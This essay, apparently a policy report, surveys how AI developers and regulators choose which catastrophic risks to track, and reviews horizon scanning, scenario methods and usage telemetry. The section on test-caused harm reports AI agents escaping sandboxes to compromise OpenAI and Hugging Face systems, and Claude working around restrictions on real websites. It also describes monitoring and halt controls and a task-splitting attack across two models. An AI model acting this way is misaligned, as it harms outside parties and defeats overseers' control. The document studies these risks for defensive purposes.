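In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Most frameworks still follow roughly this pattern. The company picks a few domains of risk, sets a capability threshold in each, tests its models, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one.

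The threat model for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a person with only basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives that person meaningful help beyond what was possible with the tools of 2021. OpenAI runs automated tests first and can order slower studies with outside experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. A group of senior staff advises on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. OpenAI needs working safeguards before it releases a model that has crossed the threshold.

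A higher threshold, "Critical", covers capabilities that would open a new route to severe harm, and requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development as well. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run. An incident during testing had also contributed to the slowdown, but the episode suggests that a risk on the list can delay very expensive work.

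### How a new risk gets onto the list

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Somebody can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- The company can test for the capability.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People could not already cause that harm, at the same scale or cost, with tools such as those of 2021.
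- The harm strikes immediately, or becomes inevitable because no remedy is feasible.

CFCs would have failed the first criterion until 1974, when chemists described how they reach the ozone layer, but would probably have met the last one because they stay in the atmosphere for so long. Emotional dependence on a chatbot probably fails the last criterion, since it develops slowly and people can recover. That exclusion seems reasonable in a policy about catastrophes. The first criterion is a bigger obstacle to preparing for new uses, because nobody can identify how a use they haven't imagined would cause harm.

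OpenAI's Research Categories are capabilities that do not yet meet its criteria for tracked categories. One of the five is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them. This is close to what distinguishes an always-on agent from a chatbot. Long-range autonomy has no release threshold of its own, but if a model with this ability also reaches High in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model misbehaving.

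OpenAI (2023) promised more, calling its first list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and saying that it would "continually run a process" to find unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Under the 2025 version, the company reviews the tracked categories periodically or when it learns significant new information, so it may not consider a new risk until somebody brings it to the company's attention. The 2023 framework gave much of the practical work to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

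Companies can also remove risks from their lists. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023, saying that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI's 2023 framework had defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A model with that ability could presumably do severe harm, whatever society did in response.

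OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, covers "harmful manipulation" along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI's own criteria had kept manipulation off the Preparedness Framework's list, and the company included it in the new document because regulators had asked about it. The new document sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit the risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

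Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. The July version has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that helps people with basic training and one for AI that replaces the rare experts who could design new weapons. The other two are for AI systems that might commit sabotage and AI that automates research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and none of the four later revisions added a domain.

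Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds, and the sabotage threshold depends partly on use. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at one company but not at another. Anthropic has to track what its models can access as well as how they score on tests, which makes the sabotage threshold unusually sensitive to new forms of use.

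Anthropic could add a new risk through the Risk Reports it must publish every three to six months. Each report must give the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Outsiders can use these criteria to challenge an omission, but the rule does not require Anthropic to search for risks it hasn't thought of. To change the policy itself, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose the change, and the board must approve it.

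Much of Anthropic's revision work in 2026 addressed risks already on the list. One way to cross the research threshold is to double the pace of AI progress, largely because AI is doing the research. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double pace would multiply it by 9², or 81. Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

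Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that it was the only company to cover all four domains the paper looked for: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and automated AI research. The paper also found more discretionary wording in Google DeepMind's framework than in some rivals', such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Despite its broader coverage, Google DeepMind did no better than the others at describing how it would identify risks not yet on its list.

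### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if the company never mentions it, 10 percent if the company barely acknowledges the idea, 50 percent if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent if it makes an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

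Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored between 0 and 10 percent on processes for finding new domains of risk. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". No company described an explicit plan to look for kinds of risk it had not already identified.

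A company that copied its best-scoring rival on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. Copying would hardly help with new risks, because no rival scores above 10 percent in that area.

The companies also did poorly at explaining why they excluded risks, with only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scoring above 10 percent. Cohere said it excluded AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control because studies of these risks lacked methodological maturity. British officials had reasoned similarly about BSE. When studies are weak, a company can reasonably decline to set a precise threshold, but it should still keep looking for the risk.

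These scores are based on what companies write down, and a company may do more or less than that. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harms nobody specified beforehand, in research from 2022. Anthropic received no credit for it because the practice did not appear in its framework, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether it had continued. xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had committed to share. Even a high score would show only that a company had promised to search, because the criteria do not measure whether the search finds anything.

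A score of zero still means that the company has made no promise outsiders can hold it to. If budgets tighten, a team that searches for new risks without a written commitment is probably easier to cut than one that runs a required test. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which requires the company to state its criteria for choosing risks. That requirement might raise its score for explaining exclusions, but probably not its score for finding new risks.

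### What the law asks companies to look for

California's SB 53, which regulates the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

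The part about crimes also covers products that don't exist yet, since an agent that steals money fits the definition whether it runs in an inbox, a robot or something nobody has built. But the words "single incident" could exclude some very large harms. If agents took $400 from each of five million people, the loss would be $2 billion, and a developer could argue that these were five million separate incidents. A prosecutor might reply that they were a single incident because one flaw caused them all.

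Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It names four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must also list other risks their model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They draw on what they know about the model and similar ones, including reports of serious incidents, then decide which risks are systemic, meaning severe and widespread enough for the Code to apply.

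| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Covered | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Threshold | Covered | Named, if no human oversees the model | Named |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Covered | Not named | Not named separately |
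| Loss of control | Threshold for sabotage by widely trusted systems | Mostly on the waiting list | Partly covered | Named | Named |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Covered | Not named | Named |
| Risks nobody has listed | Must explain its choice of risks | Periodic review | No explicit search | Covered only if they fit the definition | Signatories must search |

As written, the Code fills the gap that Stelling and colleagues found. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code. An older copy of the sample has headings for exploratory testing, open-ended red-teaming and the use of findings from both, which would give a company a place to record unexpected results.

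A company required to search for other risks may still list only the ones the Code names. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of its plans under the Code, and its four categories match the Code's four named risks. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks. They may have found nothing else serious enough, or the company may have stopped once it had covered the required four. A published list of the risks it considered and rejected would help outsiders tell which happened.

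### Do capability thresholds need a forecast of use?

Companies can defend their short lists by pointing out that they can set a capability threshold without predicting how a model will be used. If a model can guide a beginner through making a weapon, it needs safeguards whether the beginner uses a chatbot, an agent or a product that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI slowed down without having to predict who would misuse Astra or through which app. By contrast, its old cap on GPT-3's output length was useful only if propagandists wanted long articles.

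Capability thresholds are better suited to new uses than most rules about products, but somebody still has to choose which capabilities to measure, and that requires a forecast of harm. OpenAI's weapons threshold specifies the asset, the actor, the harm and much of the pathway, and leaves only the form of use open. The company would not know what to test if nobody had described the danger.

Even for a capability the company does measure, the result depends on the tools available at the time. If a model completes each step of a 20-step task correctly 90 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it will succeed about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). Now suppose somebody writes a program that detects every failed step and has the model retry it once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the whole task about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰).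 The same model could then exceed a threshold that it was safely under at release.

OpenAI acknowledges this and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed, and a significant change in how it deploys a model can also trigger a new assessment. This approach is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers, but it works less well once people have downloaded a model, because the company cannot take it back. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for models whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and other systems they work with.

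Thresholds also do nothing for domains that have none. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, a model could have become far more persuasive without triggering any safeguards under the framework. OpenAI still managed the risk by prohibiting political manipulation and investigating influence operations, but no test result for persuasion would automatically have delayed a release. Some safeguards do protect against more than the risk that triggered them. For example, security measures that protect a model from theft because of its biological capabilities also protect it from thieves who want to use it for fraud.

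Harm that comes from several weak systems together is harder to address with thresholds. In 2024 the computer scientists Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that a person can split a harmful task between two models. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse them does the easy but plainly harmful parts. Each model could pass its own company's tests. Testing pairs would help, but 20 models can form more than a million combinations of two or more, and most companies have no access to their rivals' unreleased models.

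Large numbers of copies raise a similar problem, because a threshold usually concerns what one system can do. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks partly addresses this, since it covers models that remove the bottlenecks keeping attackers from working on a larger scale. A company can also test a team of its own agents, but it would have much more trouble testing how they will behave among millions of agents run by strangers, where a new form of use might cause harm.

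### When the test itself causes the harm

A company that requires safeguards only when it releases a model assumes that the model won't harm outsiders before then. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly relied on this assumption, since it required full safeguards throughout development only for Critical capabilities. A model with High cyber capability also needed safeguards against misbehavior before large-scale use inside the company, but a test run by researchers could easily seem to affect only the company.

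OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which the company evaluated its agents' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards, so that it could see everything they were able to do. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, they also compromised parts of that company's systems, which host AI models and data.

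Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

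The test was itself a risky use of AI. Researchers started it, the agents could reach more than anyone intended, and the refusals that protect the public were deliberately weak. Isolating the test was therefore more important, because little else protected other people's computers from the agents.

OpenAI had already described much of the pathway. Its 2025 framework warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass technical limits such as sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies run untrusted software. The framework covered the harm this would do to OpenAI's own ability to track and control other risks, but not the harm an escaped model could do to people outside the company.

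A related gap was that OpenAI did not monitor every training and test run that used tools. It focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which was its largest training runs and staff use of its best models.

After the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then resumed work in stages under stricter isolation, designed so that a model could not get out through a single breach. It also extended monitoring to all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models above a certain capability level. Automatic detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious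 alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards in the autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the company's safeguards among research, use by staff and release to the public. Training now takes place without a live internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The speed of detection still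 matters, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order and an agent working at machine speed can do a lot before then. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These changes protect outsiders from the start of training rather than from the moment of release, and they do not depend on guessing which website an agent will visit. They also make it harder to learn about new forms of use. An always-on agent will deal with real websites and strangers, which a sealed copy of the internet can only approximate. A company that tests offline will probably harm fewer outsiders during testing, but it may discover some of the agent's behavior only after releasing it to customers.

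The Preparedness Framework does not yet address form of use directly, but a planned revision could change that. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the revision was under way, and OpenAI has said the new version will better reflect "the environments in which they [its future models] operate". OpenAI has not said whether it will also restore its 2023 promise to search for risks that are not on any list.

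## Horizon scanning and scenario writing

Ecologists and health agencies have explicit procedures for horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later. They use it to find issues that are not yet on their lists. The AI companies that Stelling and colleagues scored have no explicit procedures for this.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) calls early signs of change "weak signals" because it is unclear what change they point to or how large it will be. An unusual disease in wild birds or a run of patents in a neglected field could be one. A scanning team decides what to watch, collects signals from sources such as journals and news reports, judges which ones might matter, and reports those to someone who can act on them.

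### How a scan works

One of the best-known scans covers conservation. Every year since 2009, a panel of scientists, policymakers and practitioners has listed little-known issues that could affect wildlife over the next decade. Bill Sutherland, a conservation scientist, has long led the work. BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* describes a list of 15 issues, including new AI tools and changes in forest finance.

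Each panelist looks for early signs and proposes a few issues. The organizers combine the proposals into a long list, which every panelist scores privately, giving high marks to issues that are both little known and likely to have a large effect. The panel then discusses the highest-scoring issues, and people who did not propose an issue check the evidence for it and debate whether it is new. Everyone scores the remaining issues again, and the top 15 make the short list. Private scoring, like listing ideas alone before a meeting, keeps panelists from swaying each other, and the second round lets them change their minds without having to say so.

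The procedure is cheap. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) puts the organizers' annual budget at £9,000 and reports that they often spend less. They have found that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonizing the Atlantic, are the most successful, because many people have already heard of the vague ones and nobody knows how to respond to them. "AI agents could become dangerous" would be too familiar and too vague to act on. "Agents that can create other agents and give them money to spend" would be a better entry, because somebody can check product announcements for it.

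Averaging panelists' scores can eliminate an issue that only one of them understands. Suppose 20 panelists score an issue out of 1,000. Nineteen have never heard of it and give it 100, and the one who understands it gives it 900. The average is 140, so the issue will probably drop out before that panelist can explain it. A panel looking for uses that hardly anyone has noticed could let each member bring one issue to the discussion, whatever its score.

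### Forecasts, scenarios and threatcasting

A forecaster estimates how likely an event that somebody has already described is, or when it will happen. Horizon scanning comes earlier, because it supplies events worth forecasting. In scenario planning, an organization imagines several futures and asks how it would fare in each. A car company might combine high or low gas prices with high or low unemployment to get four futures to plan for.

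In *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?*, Johnson and Vanatta argue that scenario planning produces too little detail and too few clear actions. Threatcasting, which Johnson developed in 2007, is meant to provide both. Participants write a story about a person who faces a threat roughly ten years from now, then work backward to what people could do today.

*Thinking Like a Futurist* (Brown, 2021) describes the steps of a scenario-writing workshop. The organizers choose a topic, a research question and the people who will use the results, and they ask experts to record short talks. At the workshop, groups of three or four invent a character and describe how the threat affects that person's life. They then work backward from the event to find points where somebody could prevent it, limit it or help people recover. Afterwards, analysts look for themes that the stories share.

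In one story, criminals use an embarrassing video to blackmail a programmer who works on a bank's AI trading systems. They want her to insert code that will briefly crash the market. Working backward from the story, a personnel manager might decide to give employees a safe way to report such threats. The manager could do this now, and it would help against any kind of blackmail, even if criminals never attack an AI trading system.

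Another workshop imagined terrorists making smart refrigerators order far too much milk. The orders push repair parts for a port's radiation detector down the delivery queue, and the terrorists smuggle a radioactive bomb through the unprotected port. Large companies later met to work on the weaknesses in this story and immediately funded four of the five ideas from the meeting. The detail helped persuade them, but it also makes the story less likely. A plot that needs five events, each with an even chance given the ones before it, has about a 3 percent chance of happening.

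Threatcasting participants also tend to write about whatever is in the news. Brown describes a workshop on weapons of mass destruction held as COVID-19 was starting to spread. Of the 15 stories from the first round, 11 involved an engineered virus or something similar. The organizers asked for other weapons in later rounds. They could do this because they already had a list of nuclear, chemical, radiological and explosive weapons. An organizer cannot notice that the stories have left out a form of use that is on nobody's list.

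### A grid for AI

A grid can push people away from the familiar cases. The assessor picks a few features of a form of use, lists some values for each, and considers every combination. Four features matter especially for AI:

- **Who starts the action:** a person, a timer or outside event, or another AI system.
- **What the system can access:** text that somebody gives it, files and accounts, or money and physical equipment.
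- **How long it runs:** one conversation or task, several days, or with no set end.
- **Whom it deals with:** only its owner, other people, or other AI systems.

Each feature has three values, so the grid has 3⁴ = 81 cells. Chatbots occupy about three of them, and the accountant's always-on agent occupies another.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Access | How long | Deals with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
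| Ordinary chatbot | A person | Text it receives | One conversation | Its owner |
| Companion chatbot that remembers past conversations | A person | Text it receives | No set end | Its owner |
| Customer-service chatbot | A person | The company's files | One conversation | Other people |
| The accountant's always-on agent | A timer or outside event | Files and accounts | No set end | Other people |
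| An empty cell | Another AI system | Money | No set end | Other AI systems |

Suppose the assessor knows of no product that fits the last cell and has to invent one. A care home uses an agent for its purchasing. To save effort, the agent creates a second agent that keeps the kitchen stocked, pays from the home's account and has no end date. The kitchen agent deals only with suppliers' agents. When a supplier runs out of the usual bread, its agent offers another loaf at the same price, and the kitchen agent accepts. The new loaf contains nuts, and a resident with a nut allergy eats it.

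The asset is the residents' health, and the harm is a serious allergic reaction. The cause is a fault rather than an attacker, because neither agent had information about the allergy. No person placed the order, so no person saw the substitution that led to the harm. If the cook reads labels, the home already has one safeguard. It could add others, such as requiring a person to approve any substitution, or setting an automatic end date for every agent that another agent creates. The resident, like the accountant's clients, is not a user of the system.

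A scanning team can also use the exercise to decide what to watch for, in this case purchasing software that can create new agents and let them spend money. The exercise doesn't show that the accident is likely. Most of the 81 cells will be pointless, harmless or already covered by another scenario. At an hour per cell, a team would need about two working weeks to review them all, and a fifth feature with three values would triple the work.

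The grid includes only features that somebody has thought of. Every cell above describes a single system, for instance, so none covers what happens when there are many copies. If thousands of care homes used the same kitchen agent, they might all accept the same unsuitable loaf in the same week. Assessors can add the number of copies to the grid, but only if they think of it themselves. A similar grid for early radio might have combined the sender, the distance, the recipient and the kind of message, but no cell would have described broadcasting unless somebody had also included the number of listeners.

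### How well scans have done

After ten annual lists, the conservation scan's organizers reviewed the 15 topics on the first one. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely known and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. That is a good result for a panel that deliberately chose poorly known topics. But the organizers were judging their own list, and they counted only the topics on it. To measure how much the panel missed, someone would have to list the decade's most important conservation issues independently and check how many the panel had named.

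*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned of new health technologies, the way doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. Three to five years after the centre made its predictions, experts judged which technologies had made a difference. The centre had flagged 71 percent of those that did and dismissed 73 percent of those that did not.

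Only 14 percent of the technologies the centre flagged turned out to matter, because so few technologies mattered, about 6 percent judging by the published percentages. Among 1,000 technologies of this kind, about 58 would matter. The centre would flag 41 of these and miss 17, and it would also flag about 254 that made little difference. When it dismissed a technology, it was right 98 percent of the time, but someone who dismissed every technology without looking would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

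The figure for hits is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 92 percent, which is what five hits in seven cases would give. Simpson and colleagues also note that a warning can reduce a technology's impact, since health services use warnings to control what they adopt, so a correct prediction can look like a false alarm. The sample probably contained only technologies that the centre had considered, in which case one it had never heard of would not count as a miss.

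More recent studies of health scanning are less informative about misses. Spain's program identified 338 new technologies between 2016 and 2023. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, found that 31 percent of those from its main sources had received a full official assessment, and that the program had identified all of them three years earlier. That is useful notice, but the figure excludes any important technology the program overlooked. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, report that 14 of the 20 technologies Singapore's program had studied in depth belonged to fields on a Canadian agency's list of top trends. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two agencies that follow the same journals can easily miss the same technologies.

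It is also hard to learn which methods work best. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* explains that health horizon scanners have no standard guidance for reporting how they find, select and rank new technologies.

An accuracy of 14 percent would probably be acceptable to an AI company that spent an afternoon investigating each warning, but the company could not sensibly delay a product for every one. The British results therefore support using a scan to decide what to investigate next much more than they support using one to decide what to prohibit.

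### Asking the public

Scanning panels usually consist of experts, but Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, analyzed 106 short stories by ordinary Americans about how personal chatbots might help or harm people and society. Each writer also explained why the effects mattered to them.

Nearly half of the stories (51) were about everyday private life, with chatbots that kept schedules or gave dating advice. Another 21 were about business, while law appeared in three, politics in two and science in one. Forty stories described harm to individuals, such as isolation or the loss of skills, and 26 described harm to society, such as unemployment or misinformation. Most of these worries were already common in 2024, so a scanning team might learn more from the ideas that came up only once. One writer expected isolation to lower the birth rate, and another thought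 chatbots would lead people to abandon religion.

The task steered participants toward a familiar form of use, because they read a description of chatbots and saw a picture of ChatGPT's start page before they wrote. Kieslich and colleagues then removed 15 responses that were about other kinds of AI or were off topic. Both steps made sense in a study of chatbots, but a team looking for new forms of use might want to read those 15 responses first.

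OpenAI asked the public for ideas about misuse in a 2023 contest, the Preparedness Challenge. It told entrants to imagine being malicious and having unrestricted access to several of its models, including ones for speech and images, and to propose "the most unique, while still being probable" misuse that could be catastrophic. OpenAI offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credit toward using its models and promised to publish novel ideas.

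A prize for unusual ideas counters groups' tendency to repeat obvious ones, and OpenAI allowed entries outside its own risk categories. But its instructions settled much of the threat model in advance. The actor had to be malicious, so entrants had no reason to submit an accident like the one in the care home. OpenAI's example was a known type of fraud carried out with new tools, in which criminals use its models to trick workers into installing malware and shut down a power grid.

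### Asking language models

Language models can produce ideas much faster than a panel or a contest. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes several tools that use them. AHA! generates examples of how a planned AI system could harm different groups of people. While a developer builds an AI application, Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble the developer's prompt and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU AI Act. It is the most relevant of the three to uses that do not exist yet, because nobody has to describe the use first.

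A model asked to write scenarios may keep returning to a few ideas. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked GPT-4 for ten stories on each of ten broad themes concerning AI and the media. Under the theme of well-being, 90 percent of the stories discussed mental harm and none mentioned physical harm. In nine of the ten themes, GPT-4 left out at least one type of impact that people had raised in an earlier study. Barnett and colleagues therefore gave it all 50 types from that study, one at a time. Newer models may range more widely, but specific prompts would probably still help. A team could base these prompts on the cells of a grid and ask for several stories about each cell.

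Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested whether a model could trace the wider consequences of a new AI use. They tested a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that connects people who want assisted dying with providers. Six copies of a model, each given a different attitude, from alarmed to enthusiastic, listed what would happen if people adopted the use, what would follow from that, and what it would finally mean for society. In a trial run without the different attitudes, more than 90 percent of the final consequences were negative.

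The model produced many risks, but when Fröhling and colleagues repeated the process 30 times for each use, the number of distinct risks and benefits stopped growing after about 20 runs. Experts rated the griefbot risks most novel, with an average of 2.99 out of 5, while the companion chatbot's risks averaged 2.64. A separate group of experts rated risks that people had thought of, mostly between 1 and 2.3 for novelty and originality. The model's ideas therefore seemed more novel than the human ones, though only moderately novel.

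Novelty ratings can favor risks that seem new only because they are far-fetched. Many of the model's risks were broad social disasters, such as courts around the world collapsing under lawsuits about griefbots. Seven specialists reviewed its lists for the three less established uses and added 19 risks it had missed. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would ever find out. Another thought that griefbots might take over practical matters such as arranging a funeral, which families and religious communities have usually handled. These additions are more useful for a threat model because they identify a person, a situation and a place where a safeguard could go.

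Fröhling and colleagues also started from uses that people had already described. They narrowed a list of 13 candidates to four, partly by requiring that each use already appear in public debate. They dropped "AI-powered co-workers" because they could not tell how mature the technology was. The experiment shows that a model can trace the consequences of a use well beyond what most people write down, but it did not test whether a model can discover the use itself.

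### Learning from past incidents

Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, a tool that takes a user's description of a product and searches 2,034 recorded AI incidents for those that share features with it, such as the technology, industry and intended users. It then writes a scenario in which something similar happens to the new product. For an email marketing tool, it suggested a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters.

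Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens's suggestions with those of a simpler search that matched only the wording of the descriptions. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and preferred RiskLens in 86.2 percent of 246. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so the result partly measures how well the tool had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments. A person who repeated 50 of the comparisons agreed with GPT-4o in 86 percent of them, which makes the result more convincing. Still, RiskLens finds relevant old incidents rather than new dangers, and the researchers did not test whether it predicts harms that later occur.

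In another part of the study, 21 people with AI experience drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks and then revised it after using RiskLens. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the plan.

The participants also noticed factors that RiskLens left out. The original version compared products and incidents on eight features. Drawing on the participants' comments, Tang and colleagues added 13 more, including vulnerable groups, national regulations and existing safeguards. A grid does not by itself show which features it is missing. The participants found some by applying the system to a particular product and seeing where its comparisons went wrong.

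RiskLens can also show trends in categories it already has. Autonomous agents made up 1 percent of the products in its collection from May 2023 to October 2024, and 18 percent of those added between then and June 2026. GPT-4o placed all 755 of the later products in the original categories, but Tang and colleagues caution that this does not prove the categories were adequate. GPT-4o had to choose from a fixed set of values, so it could easily have given a familiar label to something new. A scanning team could allow the answer "none of these" and have a person review every product that receives it.

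## Monitoring how deployed AI is used

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has a record of how people use it, while a scanning team has to imagine possible uses. Deployment telemetry is data on how people use a released AI system, and companies usually analyze it in aggregate. OpenAI drew on such data for its 2022 review of GPT-3 misuse, and the misuse differed from what the company had expected.

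People send Claude, Anthropic's AI model, millions of messages a day, many of them private and some distressing, so reading the records directly is impractical. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and analysts normally see only descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024), the post that announced the system.

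### From conversations to clusters

An analyst first chooses a sample of conversations and some questions to ask about each one. A simple program can answer some of the questions, such as how many messages the conversation contains. Claude answers the rest, such as what the user wants done. For the accountant who pasted an email into a chat window, the answer might be "draft a polite reply to a query about an invoice".

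Clio then turns each answer into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A method called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, or clusters. It starts with *k* centers, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. For a large sample, *k* can be many thousands. Claude reads some of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and short description for it.

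Clio removes private details at several points. Claude has instructions to omit them from its answers and from the cluster descriptions. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude does a final check for descriptions that could still identify someone. Clio then arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy. For example, requests for social media captions fall under social media content, which falls under digital marketing. Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a map or a tree. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

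Clio's main advantage over a search for known kinds of misuse is that analysts don't have to list the uses beforehand, but they still have to write the questions that determine how conversations are grouped. If the only question is what task the user wants done, an accountant who reads every draft email and one whose agent answers her email overnight could end up in the same cluster. To separate them, the analyst would also have to ask who started the action and whether anyone checked the result.

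### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94 percent of them under the right subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, it got 84 percent right. The researchers partly blame the test, because Claude was evasive when writing harmful conversations and some of the subjects overlapped. Anyone using Clio to look for misuse should probably assume the lower accuracy.

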